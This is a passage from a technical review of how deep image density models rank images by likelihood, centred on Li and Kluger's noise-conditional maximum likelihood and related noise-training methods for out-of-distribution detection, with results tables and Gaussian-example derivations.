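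| Training images | iGPT | PixelCNN++ | Glow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least likely 10% | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.91, 0.98 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Single least likely image | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.13, 0.13 | 0.89, 0.84 |
| None (untrained network) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Removing the simple images from the training set left the density ranking almost unchanged, so the number of them in the set can't be the cause of the ranking. Lu and colleagues conclude that the density ranking a model learns can be largely independent of how common each kind of image was in training.

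Entropy alone could explain the 10% result, which makes it less surprising. An accurate model of the most complex photographs could rank simpler ones first even without any bias in the network.

Training on one image separates the two explanations better. A perfect fit would put all the density on that image and leave the ranking of other images undetermined, so their ranking has to come from the architecture and the way it trains. For iGPT, it must come from training, because the untrained network's ranking is unrelated to the final one. A plausible reason is that a single complex photograph contains thousands of examples of neighbouring pixels with related values, and what a network learns by predicting pixels from nearby ones works best on smoother images.

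Some of this effect can arise without a deep network. A plain Gaussian centred on the one training image would tend to give higher density to low-contrast images, because its density falls with distance and low-contrast images are on average closer to any given photograph than high-contrast ones are. Lu and colleagues do not compare their networks with such a baseline, so it is unclear how much of the correlation it would reproduce.

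The exceptions show that architecture matters. After training on one image, PixelCNN++ ranked test images by how closely their colours and textures resembled it. Lu and colleagues suspect that its convolutions overfit to the image's local appearance. Glow partly produced the usual ranking before any training, possibly because of its initialisation. Nalisnick and colleagues initialised the last layer of each coupling network to zero, so every coupling layer at first passes its input through unchanged. The flow's density then depends mainly on how far the pixel values are from zero, which favours low-contrast images if the values are centred.

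Lu and colleagues say they have not explained why the same ranking keeps appearing across architectures, estimators and training sets. Their title, *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, attributes it to deep networks, which may be too narrow. JPEG is a fixed procedure with no trained network, yet sorting CIFAR-10 images by JPEG file size gives nearly the same order as PixelCNN++ does. Any method that saves bits by exploiting the similarity of neighbouring pixels will give smooth images short codes, and a short code corresponds to a high probability.

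## Noise-conditional maximum likelihood

If a model's density depends mainly on how well pixels predict their neighbours, small random errors in the pixels should lower that density. Li and Kluger (2022), in *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, measured the drop and proposed noise-conditional maximum likelihood (NCML) to reduce it. NCML trains one model on images at many noise levels, with the noise level as an input.

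### Changing pixel values by one

The test applies to images with whole-number pixel values. For a chosen probability π, each value independently goes up by one with probability π/2, down by one with probability π/2, and otherwise stays the same. At π = 1, every value changes.

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.71 brightness steps (0.0028 on a scale from 0 to 1) at π = 0.5 and 1 step (0.0039) at π = 1. It is barely visible, and fainter than the noise Lu and colleagues used to reverse the order of SVHN and CIFAR-10.

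Li and Kluger ran the test on several kinds of model, including the Sparse Transformer (an autoregressive model that can use distant pixels in its predictions), a very deep VAE, and the variational diffusion model (VDM). The table gives bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

| Model | Kind | Clean images | π = 0.5 | π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Autoregressive | 2.92 | 3.84 | 4.01 |
| Sparse Transformer | Autoregressive | 2.80 | 3.82 | 3.98 |
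| Flow++ | Flow | 3.09 | 3.86 | 4.08 |
| DenseFlow | Flow | 2.98 | 3.80 | 4.02 |
| Very deep VAE | VAE | 2.84 | 3.90 | 4.10 |
| VDM | Diffusion | 2.49 | 3.75 | 3.97 |

At π = 0.5, the Sparse Transformer needs 1.02 more bits per dimension. Over a whole image, that is about 3,100 bits, which lowers the density by a factor of 10^943. The per-dimension increase is almost as large as the 1.075-bit gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs under Glow.

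The noise also removes most of the differences between models. VDM's lead over the Sparse Transformer shrinks from 0.31 bits on clean images to 0.07 at π = 0.5 and 0.01 at π = 1. Part of the lead on clean images comes from extra training images made by flipping, rotating and recolouring the originals. *Variational Diffusion Models* (2021) reports 2.65 bits for VDM without them. Li and Kluger conclude that much of the recent progress in likelihood came from modelling the last bit of each pixel value, which has little to do with what an image shows.

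They are also concerned about how autoregressive models generate images. During training, such a model predicts each pixel from the correct earlier ones, but during generation it has to use its own outputs, which contain small errors. If one of these errors can substantially change later predictions, errors build up, and the model can't go back to correct them.

### The training objective

Ordinary maximum likelihood uses only clean images. NCML instead maximises

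E_t E_x [log p(x | t)],

where t is a random noise level and x is a training image with that much noise. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a training image and draw a noise level t, with all levels from 0 to a maximum T equally likely.
2. Add the corresponding noise to the image.
3. Give the network the noisy image and t, and adjust its weights to raise the density of that image at that level.

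Setting t = 0 after training gives a density for clean images. An autoregressive model computes this density exactly in one pass, while a diffusion model may need hundreds or thousands of passes.

For a finite set of noise levels, Li and Kluger rewrite the objective as

E[log p(x | 0)] + Σ λ_t E[log p(x | t)],

where the sum covers the levels above zero and λ_t is the probability of level t divided by that of level zero. The first term is ordinary maximum likelihood. They interpret the second as regularisation, an addition to the objective that steers training towards some solutions over others.

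Noise-conditional maximum likelihood regularises the clean density only indirectly, because none of the added terms contains that density. A network with unlimited capacity could learn every noise level separately, and its density at t = 0 would be as sensitive to noise as it would be without those terms. Li and Kluger were therefore surprised to find less sensitivity at t = 0. Their explanation is that one network of limited capacity has to model all the noise levels, so what it learns from noisy images affects its density for clean ones. If so, the benefit at t = 0 should shrink as networks grow. All their networks had 73 million parameters, so they did not test this.

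The result for VDM also suggests that training with noise does not always produce the effect. VDM trains on many noise levels and receives the level as an input, yet at t = 0 it lost 1.26 bits at π = 0.5, the largest loss in the table.

The noise label itself contributes to the sensitivity. The noise level of an image of this size can largely be estimated from the image alone. *Is Noise Conditioning Necessary for Denoising Generative Models?* (2025) shows that a noisy image is consistent with a narrower range of noise levels when it has more pixel values. If the 3,072 clean values are known, the standard deviation of Gaussian noise added to them can be estimated to within about 1.3%.

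Without the label, a model would learn a mixture of all the noise levels. With 1,000 equally likely levels, the ideal mixture gives an image at least a thousandth of the density that an ideal model of its own noise level would give it. Dropping the label would therefore lower the log-likelihood by at most 10 bits per image, or 0.003 bits per dimension, and the model would give high density to images with any amount of noise found in its training data. An ideal model with the label set to t = 0 should give noisy images low density.

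### Noise schedules and the network

Li and Kluger took three ways of adding noise from *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2020). Here ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and a is a factor that falls from 1 as t rises.

| Schedule | Noisy image | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Variance exploding (VE) | x + σε | σ grows without limit and the image keeps its contrast |
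| Variance preserving (VP) | ax + √(1 − a²) ε | The image fades as noise grows, so data with variance 1 keep that variance |
| Sub-variance preserving (sub-VP) | ax + (1 − a²) ε | The image fades equally fast, but with less noise |

When a² is 0.99, for example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the VP schedule and 0.01 in the sub-VP schedule.

A diffusion model has to add noise until almost nothing of the image remains, because generation starts from pure noise, but NCML can stop much earlier. Li and Kluger aimed for a maximum noise of about 10 brightness steps and called their end times "somewhat arbitrary".

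The paper lists T = 0.1 for VP and 0.025 for sub-VP. With Song and colleagues' constants and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1, these give about 41 steps and 1 step. Swapping the two values gives 12 and 13 steps, much closer to the target, so the paper probably lists them the wrong way round.

With either set of values, the VP model trained on very few nearly clean images. With the exchanged values, the noise exceeds one brightness step after about 2% of the VP range and 24% of the sub-VP range. With the listed values, it does so after 0.6% and 94%. Since every noise level is equally likely, at least 98% of the VP model's training images had noise stronger than one step. This would help explain why the VP model fits clean images worst.

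The network is a PixelCNN++ with attention layers, which let it use distant pixels. Another layer converts t into a set of wave-like signals and passes them to every block of the network. Training took 500,000 steps, or about a week and a half.

### Sampling in two stages

Li and Kluger could generate images by setting t = 0 and drawing one pixel after another, but errors still build up that way. They use two stages instead:

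1. Set t to a level above zero and draw a noisy image pixel by pixel. The density is less sensitive to small errors at this level.
2. Remove the noise gradually, as a diffusion model does, using the score at each noise level.

The second stage needs no further training, because backpropagation gives the score directly from log p(x | t). This stage changes all the pixels together, so it can correct mistakes that a purely autoregressive sampler would have to keep.

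They judged the samples by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It uses a network trained to classify photographs. Researchers pass real and generated images through the network, record the features it computes near its output, and calculate the mean m and covariance matrix C of each set. Then

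FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

FID is zero when both the means and the covariances match. Heusel and colleagues found that adding noise or blur to images raises FID, whereas blur improves likelihood. FID also evaluates only images the model generates, so it doesn't measure the density the model assigns to unfamiliar ones.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The table compares ordinary training with NCML for the same architecture. All likelihoods are for t = 0.

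| Training | Clean images | π = 0.5 | π = 1 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.91 | 3.83 | 3.99 | 46.72 |
| NCML, VE | 2.87 | 3.75 | 3.95 | 32.71 |
| NCML, sub-VP | 2.95 | 3.69 | 3.94 | 23.42 |
| NCML, VP | 3.20 | 3.62 | 3.91 | 12.09 |

The VP model looks the most robust, but more than half of its advantage over ordinary training comes from scoring worse on clean images. At π = 0.5, the gap between its scores on clean and perturbed images is 0.42 bits, compared with 0.92 for ordinary training. Of that 0.50-bit reduction, 0.29 bits come from a worse score on clean images and only 0.21 from a better score on perturbed ones. At π = 1, the gap narrows by 0.37 bits, but the score on perturbed images improves by only 0.08.

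VE training has the smallest effect on this test, but it improves the likelihood of both clean and perturbed images. The gain is 0.04 bits for clean images, and for perturbed images it is 0.08 bits at π = 0.5 and 0.04 bits at π = 1. Because the two gains are equal at π = 1, the gap there stays at 1.08 bits.

The change in FID is much larger. A workshop version, *Noise-conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation with Score-based Sampling* (2022), reports a best FID of 13.50, still far below 46.72. The two diffusion models with a listed FID, VDM and ScoreFlow, score better, at 7.41 and 5.40.

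Li and Kluger credit both the training and the refinement stage for the better samples. They report no FID for NCML models sampled directly at t = 0, so it isn't clear how much each contributes to the improvement. The schedule with the best samples also has the worst clean likelihood, so the better FID is not evidence of a better density for clean images.

### Results on faces and ImageNet

Li and Kluger repeated the likelihood test on images of 64 × 64 pixels.

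| Training | CelebA, clean | CelebA, π = 0.5 | CelebA, π = 1 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, π = 0.5 | ImageNet, π = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.25 | 3.72 | 4.35 | 3.49 | 3.68 | 3.88 |
| NCML, VE | 2.22 | 3.63 | 4.21 | 3.32 | 3.67 | 3.85 |
| NCML, sub-VP | 2.31 | 3.44 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 3.66 | 3.82 |
| NCML, VP | 2.48 | 3.14 | 3.67 | 3.43 | 3.63 | 3.79 |

The faces give the best evidence that NCML reduces sensitivity. With the VP schedule, the loss at π = 0.5 falls from 1.47 bits to 0.66. Of that 0.81-bit reduction, 0.58 bits come from better likelihood on perturbed faces and 0.23 from worse likelihood on clean ones. Clean faces also take fewer bits than clean CIFAR-10 photographs, so the ordinary model's likelihood has more room to worsen when noise makes the faces' smooth areas unpredictable.

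On ImageNet, all three schedules improve the likelihood of both clean and perturbed images, but the gap between them at π = 0.5 grows from 0.19 bits under ordinary training to 0.35 with VE because the clean likelihood improves more. The ordinary model is worse at every value of π, although its smaller gap would make it seem more robust. A small gap is therefore useful evidence only alongside the likelihoods.

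### How much of the loss a model could avoid

A lossless code has to record one-step noise even when a viewer wouldn't notice it. By the entropy identity, a model's average loss on perturbed images is their entropy plus a KL divergence that measures how poorly the model fits them. Independent noise can't lower the entropy of the images and usually raises it, so even a perfect model of the perturbed images would normally need more bits than a perfect model of the clean ones. Li and Kluger report the total loss, which doesn't show how much comes from each term.

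At π = 1, some of the loss is avoidable. The noise moves every pixel value up or down by one at random, so it has one bit of entropy per value. A model that draws an image from VDM and then applies this noise would have a loss on perturbed images of at most VDM's clean loss plus that one bit, or 2.49 + 1 = 3.49 bits per dimension. The best NCML model's loss is 3.91.

An equal mixture of VDM and this noisy version would need at most one more bit per image than VDM alone on clean photographs, and only about 3.49 bits per dimension on perturbed ones. It would beat every model in the test at π = 1, but only because its designer knew which noise to expect. Its density for house numbers could be as high as before. A model can therefore pass the test without ranking unfamiliar images any better.

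At π = 0.5 the noise has 1.5 bits of entropy, because a value can also stay the same. The same construction then guarantees a loss of at most 3.99 bits. All the tested models have a lower loss than that, so this bound doesn't show how much of their loss is avoidable.

Some sensitivity to noise is also correct. In a photograph with a pure white background, neighbouring pixels may all have the value 255. Independent one-step changes to those pixels would be extremely rare, so an accurate model should assign much lower density to the noisy version. In the Gaussian example of coarse and fine directions, one-step noise lowers even a perfect model's log-likelihood by about 0.11 bits per fine direction. Where the natural variation is only one step, the reduction is 0.72 bits.

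Li and Kluger apply a different standard. They reason that people can hardly tell the two versions apart, so a human-like model of images would treat them alike. This is a sensible aim for generating pictures for people to look at, but less so for adversarial defence, which they mention as a use of likelihood. This defence can require detecting changes that are too small to see but still mislead a classifier.

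### Training noise in the Gaussian example

The Gaussian example also shows how training noise can affect the ranking of images. Its variance is 1 in the coarse directions and 0.0001 in the fine directions. Training on images with noise of standard deviation σ = 0.02 adds 0.0004 to both variances, which raises the fine variance to 0.0005 and barely changes the coarse variance.

Suppose we add the same training noise to every image before computing its density. Further noise of 0.02 then lowers the log-density by 0.0004 / (2 × 0.0005) = 0.4 nats per fine direction, compared with 2 nats under the clean density. A blurred image has only the training noise in its fine directions, so its average x² / (2 × 0.0005) is 0.4, compared with 0.5 for a sharp image. This gives the blurred image an advantage of 0.1 nats per fine direction, down from 0.5 under the clean density.

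| Change to the image | Clean density | Density at noise level 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Add further noise of 0.02, per fine direction | −2 nats | −0.4 nats |
| Remove fine detail, per fine direction | +0.5 nats | +0.1 nats |
| Halve the contrast, per fine direction | +0.375 nats | +0.075 nats |
| Halve the contrast, per coarse direction | +0.375 nats | +0.375 nats |

All the effects in the fine directions shrink to a fifth of their original size, but none changes sign. The advantage of low coarse contrast barely changes, because noise of 0.02 is tiny compared with the variation in the coarse directions.

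A fivefold reduction may make little difference to detection. With 3,000 fine directions out of 3,072, a blurred image's average log-density advantage over a sharp one falls from 1,500 nats to 300. The log-densities of ordinary images have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so nearly every blurred image still ranks above nearly every sharp one. At a noise level of 0.1, the advantage falls to about 15 nats and the AUROC for detecting blurred images rises to about 0.39. More noise brings the AUROC closer to 0.5 but never above it.

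The example also reproduces the trade-off in the CIFAR-10 results. Compared with the clean density, the density trained at noise level 0.02 is about 0.4 nats lower per fine direction for clean images and 1.2 nats higher for images with matching noise. Together, these differences account for the full drop in sensitivity from 2 nats to 0.4.

An ideal NCML model would show this lower sensitivity only when t is above zero. At t = 0 it would learn the clean density, and test noise would still lower the log-density by the full 2 nats. Li and Kluger found that sensitivity falls as t rises. It becomes small at around the level where the training noise changes each pixel by one step on average, which is also the size of the test noise. The Gaussian formula predicts much the same, since test noise lowers the log-density by at most 0.5 nats per direction when the training noise is at least as strong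 as the test noise.

It is unknown whether real NCML models rank unfamiliar images any better. Li and Kluger mention OOD detection as a use for likelihood but did not test it. Li later tested detection with a different method, the cascaded diffusion model from *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (Li, Basri and Kluger, 2025). Li and Kluger also say that NCML models are "by no means robust", even to imperceptible noise.

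### Related experiments

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of NCML on autoregressive image models. The closest experiment is in *Denoising Deep Generative Models* (2022), where Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues independently tried the same objective on flows and VAEs. They wanted to prevent manifold overfitting, which test likelihood can't detect, so they measured FID. The table gives their flow results, averaged over three training runs.

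| Training of the flow | MNIST | FashionMNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added noise | 137.2 | 110.5 | 231.9 | 222.7 |
| One fixed noise level | 103.2 | 72.3 | 222.0 | 222.9 |
| Many levels, given as an input | 87.4 | 73.3 | 206.0 | 225.4 |

Noise helped on the two greyscale datasets, but MNIST was the only one where using many noise levels was clearly better than using one. Neither method helped on CIFAR-10. For VAEs, the only substantial gain from the many-level method was on SVHN, where FID fell from 311.5 to 290.0. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues suspect that the noise was too weak to prevent manifold overfitting.

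They generated images directly at noise level zero, without gradual refinement. That may be why they saw no improvement comparable to Li and Kluger's on CIFAR-10, but their models were also much weaker generators to begin with. They tested a single denoising step on models trained at one fixed noise level, and it did not help consistently either.

Diffusion training has a closely related objective. Kingma and Gao (2023) prove in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* that many diffusion losses equal the average negative ELBO of noisy images over a range of noise levels, up to a constant. This holds if the weight on the denoising error never falls as the noise increases. NCML has the same form but uses the exact likelihood instead of the bound. Kingma and Gao suggest training autoregressive transformers on such an objective to compare them fairly with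 diffusion models, but leave the experiment to future work.

Their analysis also offers a reason why better samples can come with worse likelihood on clean images. In the diffusion losses they study, clean images typically get very little of the total weight, so fitting the faintest detail does little to reduce the loss. The VP schedule has a similar effect because it makes nearly clean images rare in training.

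Training with noise has also helped autoregressive models outside image generation. *Continuous Autoregressive Models with Noise Augmentation Avoid Error Accumulation* describes a music model that generates a sequence of continuous vectors. The method adds random noise to the earlier vectors during training, so the model learns to continue from imperfect inputs, and adds a little noise during generation. This maintains audio quality over long sequences. The method addresses the same build-up of errors as NCML, but it adds noise to the context from which the model predicts, and it aims to improve generation rather than provide a density for judging inputs.

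## Other ways to train a density model with noise

NCML is one of several ways to train a density model with noise. The methods differ in how much noise they add, whether the network receives the noise level as an input, and whether the resulting density describes clean or noisy images. Most are designed to produce better samples, so their tests provide little evidence about detection. One method designed for detection trains a second model on corrupted images and subtracts its log-density from the main model's.

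### One fixed noise level

Meng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Autoregressive Modeling with Distribution Smoothing*, started from a problem with generated images. Autoregressive models often give high likelihood to their own unrealistic samples. Meng and colleagues compared these samples to adversarial examples, inputs that make a classifier confidently wrong, and borrowed a defence that adds random noise. Their method uses two PixelCNN++ networks:

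1. The first learns the density p(x̃) of images with Gaussian noise.
2. The second takes the noisy image as an input and learns the density p(x | x̃) of the clean one.

The noise level never changes, so neither network needs it as an input. For CIFAR-10, the noise is plainly visible, with a standard deviation of 0.3 on pixel values from −1 to 1, or about 38 brightness steps.

Noise makes the first network's task easier because it removes abrupt changes in density. For a small noise variance η, the average log-density of noisy images is approximately

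E[log p(x)] + (η/2) Σ E[∂² log p(x) / ∂xᵢ²].

The second term is negative near a peak, so training on noisy images penalises sharp peaks. In the Gaussian example of coarse and fine directions, the second derivative of the log-density along a direction with variance s² is −1/s². The penalty is η/(2s²), exactly the amount by which noise of variance η lowers the log-density. Training on noisy images therefore directly rewards a density that is less sensitive to noise.

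That benefit belongs to the first network. Combining the two networks gives a density for clean images, which Meng and colleagues estimate with a lower bound:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x̃)] − E[log q(x̃ | x)] + E[log p(x | x̃)],

where q is the noise distribution. If both networks were perfect, the combined density would be the true density of clean images, with all its sensitivity to noise. The first network's density would behave very differently. In the Gaussian example, noise this strong shrinks the effect of fine detail to less than half a percent of its original size, while the effect of coarse contrast hardly changes.

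On CIFAR-10, the two networks lowered FID from 54.25 for an ordinary PixelCNN++ to 29.83. Removing the noise in one step with the first network's gradient instead gave an FID of 57.53, so the improvement depended on the second network. The likelihood got worse, from 2.92 bits per dimension to at most 3.53. When Meng and colleagues made the noise variance trainable, the likelihood improved but the samples looked worse. They did not test whether either density is lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

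Fixed noise also helps flows, whose likelihood can grow without limit when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface (manifold overfitting). *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* describes Horvat and Pfister's solution, the denoising normalizing flow, which "inflates" the data by adding Gaussian noise, fits a density in the full space, and then "deflates" the result to recover the density along the surface. According to *ManiFlow* (2022), the method splits the flow's dimensions into two sets and assumes that the noise does not affect one of them.

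A simple case shows what deflation has to undo. Suppose the surface has d dimensions in a space of D and is nearly flat at the scale of the noise. At a point on the surface, the noisy density is then approximately the density along the surface multiplied by

(2πσ²)^(−(D − d)/2).

For σ = 0.01, each direction missing from the surface adds about 3.7 nats to the log-density. This doesn't affect the ranking if every image has the same number of missing directions. Kamkari and colleagues argue that simple images have more of them. If so, simple images gain an advantage that applying the same correction to every image wouldn't remove.

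Zhai and colleagues instead add noise to make the training inputs of their flow, TarFlow, cover more of the space. TarFlow consists of transformer blocks that process an image patch by patch, with alternate blocks working in opposite directions. Training maps a limited number of images to latent points, but generation starts from points that can lie anywhere in the Gaussian. The best samples came from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.05 on pixel values from −1 to 1, or about 6 brightness levels. The trained model generates noisy images, so Zhai and colleagues clean them up by taking one step along the score.

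Zhai and colleagues used ordinary dequantization instead of this noise for their likelihood results. With it, TarFlow became the first model to score below 3 bits per dimension on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. That result is therefore not evidence that stronger training noise improves the density of clean images.

The effect of noise also depends on whether training draws new noise each time it uses an image or adds noise only once. *From Core to Detail* (2026), which trains a different kind of flow with noise of standard deviation 0.05, explains why. A finite training set consists of isolated points, so a flow could reach unlimited likelihood by memorising them. Adding noise once only moves the points. If the noise is new at every step, the best possible density is a smooth average of Gaussians, one centred on each training image. *Generalizing Score-based generative models for Heavy-tailed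 Distributions* (2026) compares both options for TarFlow and finds that new noise helps more as the noise level rises.

A network that reached this optimum would still be a poor model of new photographs. With σ = 0.05, a photograph that differed from its nearest training image by 0.2 in every pixel value would have a log-density 8 nats per dimension below the peak. A useful model must depart from the training-set optimum to generalise, so its density for unfamiliar images again depends heavily on the network's inductive bias.

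### Many noise levels in one flow

*SoftFlow* (2020) trained a flow with many noise levels two years before NCML. It adds noise of varying strength to the training data and gives the flow the noise level as an input, then sets the level to zero to generate clean data. The method is meant for generating realistic samples rather than detecting unfamiliar inputs. It addresses a limitation of invertible networks, which can't turn a full-dimensional Gaussian into data on a surface with fewer dimensions.

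Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising*, found that TarFlow's samples have rich texture but poor overall structure when the noise is weak, and good structure but blurry images after denoising when the noise is strong. They call this the noise dilemma, and they associate SoftFlow's sampling at zero noise with the weak-noise problem of poor structure.

Their solution, iTARFlow, trains one TarFlow on noise levels drawn uniformly from 0.01 to a maximum, and gives the model the level as an input. It generates images in the same two stages as Li and Kluger's models, starting from the maximum noise level. Five denoising steps gave good-looking images, and ten were enough for the best FID.

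Unlike NCML, iTARFlow never trains on clean images. Chen and colleagues stop at a noise level of 0.01 because training becomes unstable below that. The model's densities are therefore fitted only to noisy images.

Chen and colleagues also describe how other successors to TarFlow handle the noise. Gu and colleagues train on compressed image codes with moderate noise and use a fine-tuned decoder to produce clean pixels. Zheng and colleagues start with moderate noise and gradually reduce it during training. All these choices are meant to improve image quality, and image quality doesn't show whether the models would give higher density to house numbers or to photographs.

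### Subtracting the density of a noise-trained model

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) used training noise specifically for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. They assumed that each input combines a background, whose statistics are common to many kinds of data, with content specific to the training set. In clothing pictures, the background includes the black pixels around the garment. The log-density of FashionMNIST and MNIST images under a PixelCNN++ had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of black pixels.

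The method trains two models with the same architecture. The first, p, learns from the original data. The second, p₀, learns from corrupted data, in which each pixel value has a probability μ of being swapped for a random one of the 256 possible values. Neither model takes μ as an input. The corruption should destroy the specific content but preserve the background statistics, so that the background cancels in the log-likelihood ratio

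LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x).

A low ratio indicates an unfamiliar input. The inputs to be judged stay uncorrupted.

Ren and colleagues also applied the method to DNA. They trained on sequences of 250 bases from ten genera of bacteria known before 2011 and tested on 60 genera first discovered after 2016. The share of bases that are G or C varies widely between bacteria and strongly affected the density. The table gives AUROC values averaged over ten runs. For the last column, they also penalised large weights when training the second model.

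| Training set | OOD set | Density | Ratio | Ratio with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 |
| Known bacteria | Newly discovered bacteria | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 |

The best corruption rate was usually 0.3 for FashionMNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, and it was 0.2 for DNA. Ren and colleagues chose the rates using OOD data that differed from the final test data: NotMNIST pictures of letters, greyscale CIFAR-10 images, and DNA from bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016.

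The entropy identity shows when the ratio should work. For familiar images from P and unfamiliar ones from Q, the average ratios are

E_P[LLR] = KL(P‖p₀) − KL(P‖p)

E_Q[LLR] = KL(Q‖p₀) − KL(Q‖p).

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem pointed out that the entropies cancel in the ratio. On average, the ratio ranks the two sets correctly if corrupting the training data worsens the fit to familiar images more than the fit to unfamiliar ones.

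The likelihood ratio can favour CIFAR-10 even if the noise-trained model ranks images wrongly by itself. Ren and colleagues' first model encodes CIFAR-10 at 3.20 bits per dimension and SVHN at 2.15, an advantage of 1.05 bits for SVHN. For the ratio to favour CIFAR-10 on average, the noise-trained model must give SVHN an even larger advantage. Training with noise therefore produces a second model with a stronger inversion, and subtracting its log-likelihood from the first model's corrects the average ranking.

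How well the correction works depends on the settings and on the OOD set. For one FashionMNIST run, Ren and colleagues report AUROCs from 0.358 to 0.798 on the NotMNIST letters across nine combinations of corruption rate and weight penalty. Using slightly corrupted clothing images instead of real OOD data to choose the settings, they selected a corruption rate of 0.1 and the strongest weight penalty. That combination scored 0.958 on MNIST digits but only 0.414 on NotMNIST in this run, which is worse than guessing.

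Another comparison suggests that the ratio's success depends on how the two density models generalize to unfamiliar images, not just on the formula. A perfect classifier trained on equal numbers of original and corrupted images would output log-odds of exactly log p(x) − log p₀(x). Ren and colleagues trained a classifier this way, although they tuned its corruption rate separately, and its AUROC was 0.508 for SVHN and 0.455 for MNIST. The ratio worked far better when they computed it from two density models. They suggest that density models capture more fundamental features of the data, while a classifier needs only those that reveal the corruption.

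The ratio would fail in the Gaussian example. Removing fine detail raises the clean log-density by 0.5 nats per fine direction and the log-density at noise level 0.02 by 0.1 nats, so the log-ratio is still 0.4 nats per direction higher for the blurred image. The ratio does cancel the advantage of low coarse contrast, because that advantage is almost the same under both densities. This calculation uses exact densities and Gaussian noise instead of random pixel values, so it doesn't predict Ren and colleagues' results. But it shows that subtracting a noise-trained log-density doesn't always remove the preference for smooth images.

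### One energy function for all noise levels

The methods described so far maximise likelihood. Guth and colleagues instead use dual score matching, which fits the gradients of the log-density. Their network takes a noisy image y and the noise variance t, and outputs the energy U(y, t) = −log p(y | t).

Matching only the gradient with respect to the image can leave the density badly wrong. Guth and colleagues give the example of an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, both centred at zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Nearly all the samples lie in two thin shells, about 32 and 126 units from the centre. A network can learn the correct gradient within each shell, but it has no data between the shells from which to learn how much higher the density is in one than in the other.

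The second gradient, with respect to the noise variance, supplies this information. Adding enough noise merges the shells, so their densities can be compared by following a path through noisier data. If x is the clean image, the two gradients of the true energy are

∇_y U(y, t) = E[(y − x)/t | y]

∂U(y, t)/∂t = E[D/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²) | y].

Both right-hand sides are averages over the clean images that could have produced y. At each training step, the method adds noise of a random variance between 10^−9 and 10^3 to an image. It then computes the squared error between each of the network's two gradients and the corresponding quantity inside the average. These errors are the two losses, which the method adds with weights that keep them on a similar scale. The first is the usual denoising loss of diffusion models, and the second keeps the energies consistent across noise levels. In the two-Gaussian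 example, using both losses recovers the true density.

On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, the network scored 3.36 bits per dimension. Guth and colleagues list 3.40 for the variational diffusion model and 2.99 for TarFlow. The data preparation and the type of estimate differ, but these differences are unlikely to explain TarFlow's lead, because Guth and colleagues believe TarFlow used the version of ImageNet that normally needs more bits.

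They also tested whether the densities of individual images depend on the training sample. They divided the training images into two halves, trained a network on N images from each, and compared the log-densities that the two networks gave to all 2N images. With small N, the values differed widely. At N = 100,000, they were nearly identical, even though each image had been in only one network's training set. The values for high-density images needed the most training data to converge.

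This agreement rules out memorisation as the main source of the values, but both networks could still share an error. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that the networks could be biased, and Lu and colleagues' experiments make this a serious possibility, since iGPT learned nearly its usual ranking from a single image. The low bits per dimension are better evidence of accuracy, but they measure only the average over familiar images.

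Even after training at many noise levels, the energy network gives sparse images the highest density and densely textured ones the lowest. Changing images to raise their density generally made them smoother, while lowering their density made them noisier. When Guth and colleagues trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10, the images with unusually high density were greyscale.

They explain the ranking with a calculation that applies to any accurate model. Suppose a class of images makes up a share f of the data and fills a volume V evenly. Its density is f/V. In D dimensions, the volume grows roughly as r^D, where r is the typical size of the region, so

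−log p = D log r − log f.

Halving how often a class occurs lowers the log-density of its images by one bit. For an image with 4,096 pixel values, reducing r by 1% raises it by 59 bits. The density therefore depends much more on how varied a class is than on how common it is. By this reasoning, training with noise would not make an accurate model give rare but simple images a lower density than ordinary photographs.

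The enormous range of densities among ImageNet test images also complicates the typical-set explanation, which assumes that nearly all familiar images have a similar log-density. Low-density images can occur alongside high-density ones because they fill a much larger volume. A typicality test that accepts this whole range would also accept many simple unfamiliar images.

To measure the volume around an image, Guth and colleagues use the error of the best possible denoiser:

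effective dimension = E‖x − E[x | y]‖² / t.

If the images near x lie on a flat surface of d dimensions, a good denoiser removes the noise pointing away from the surface but not the noise along it. The remaining error is td, so the formula gives d. High-density images had fewer effective dimensions than low-density ones, as Kamkari and colleagues' explanation of the inversion predicts. The number of effective dimensions also depended on the noise level, so a single count does not fully describe an image.

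As the noise variance grows, the average log-densities of noisy versions of different images converge to the same value. Strong noise therefore removes the advantage of simple images by making all images look alike, as in the Gaussian example. Guth and colleagues did not test whether some intermediate noise level separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

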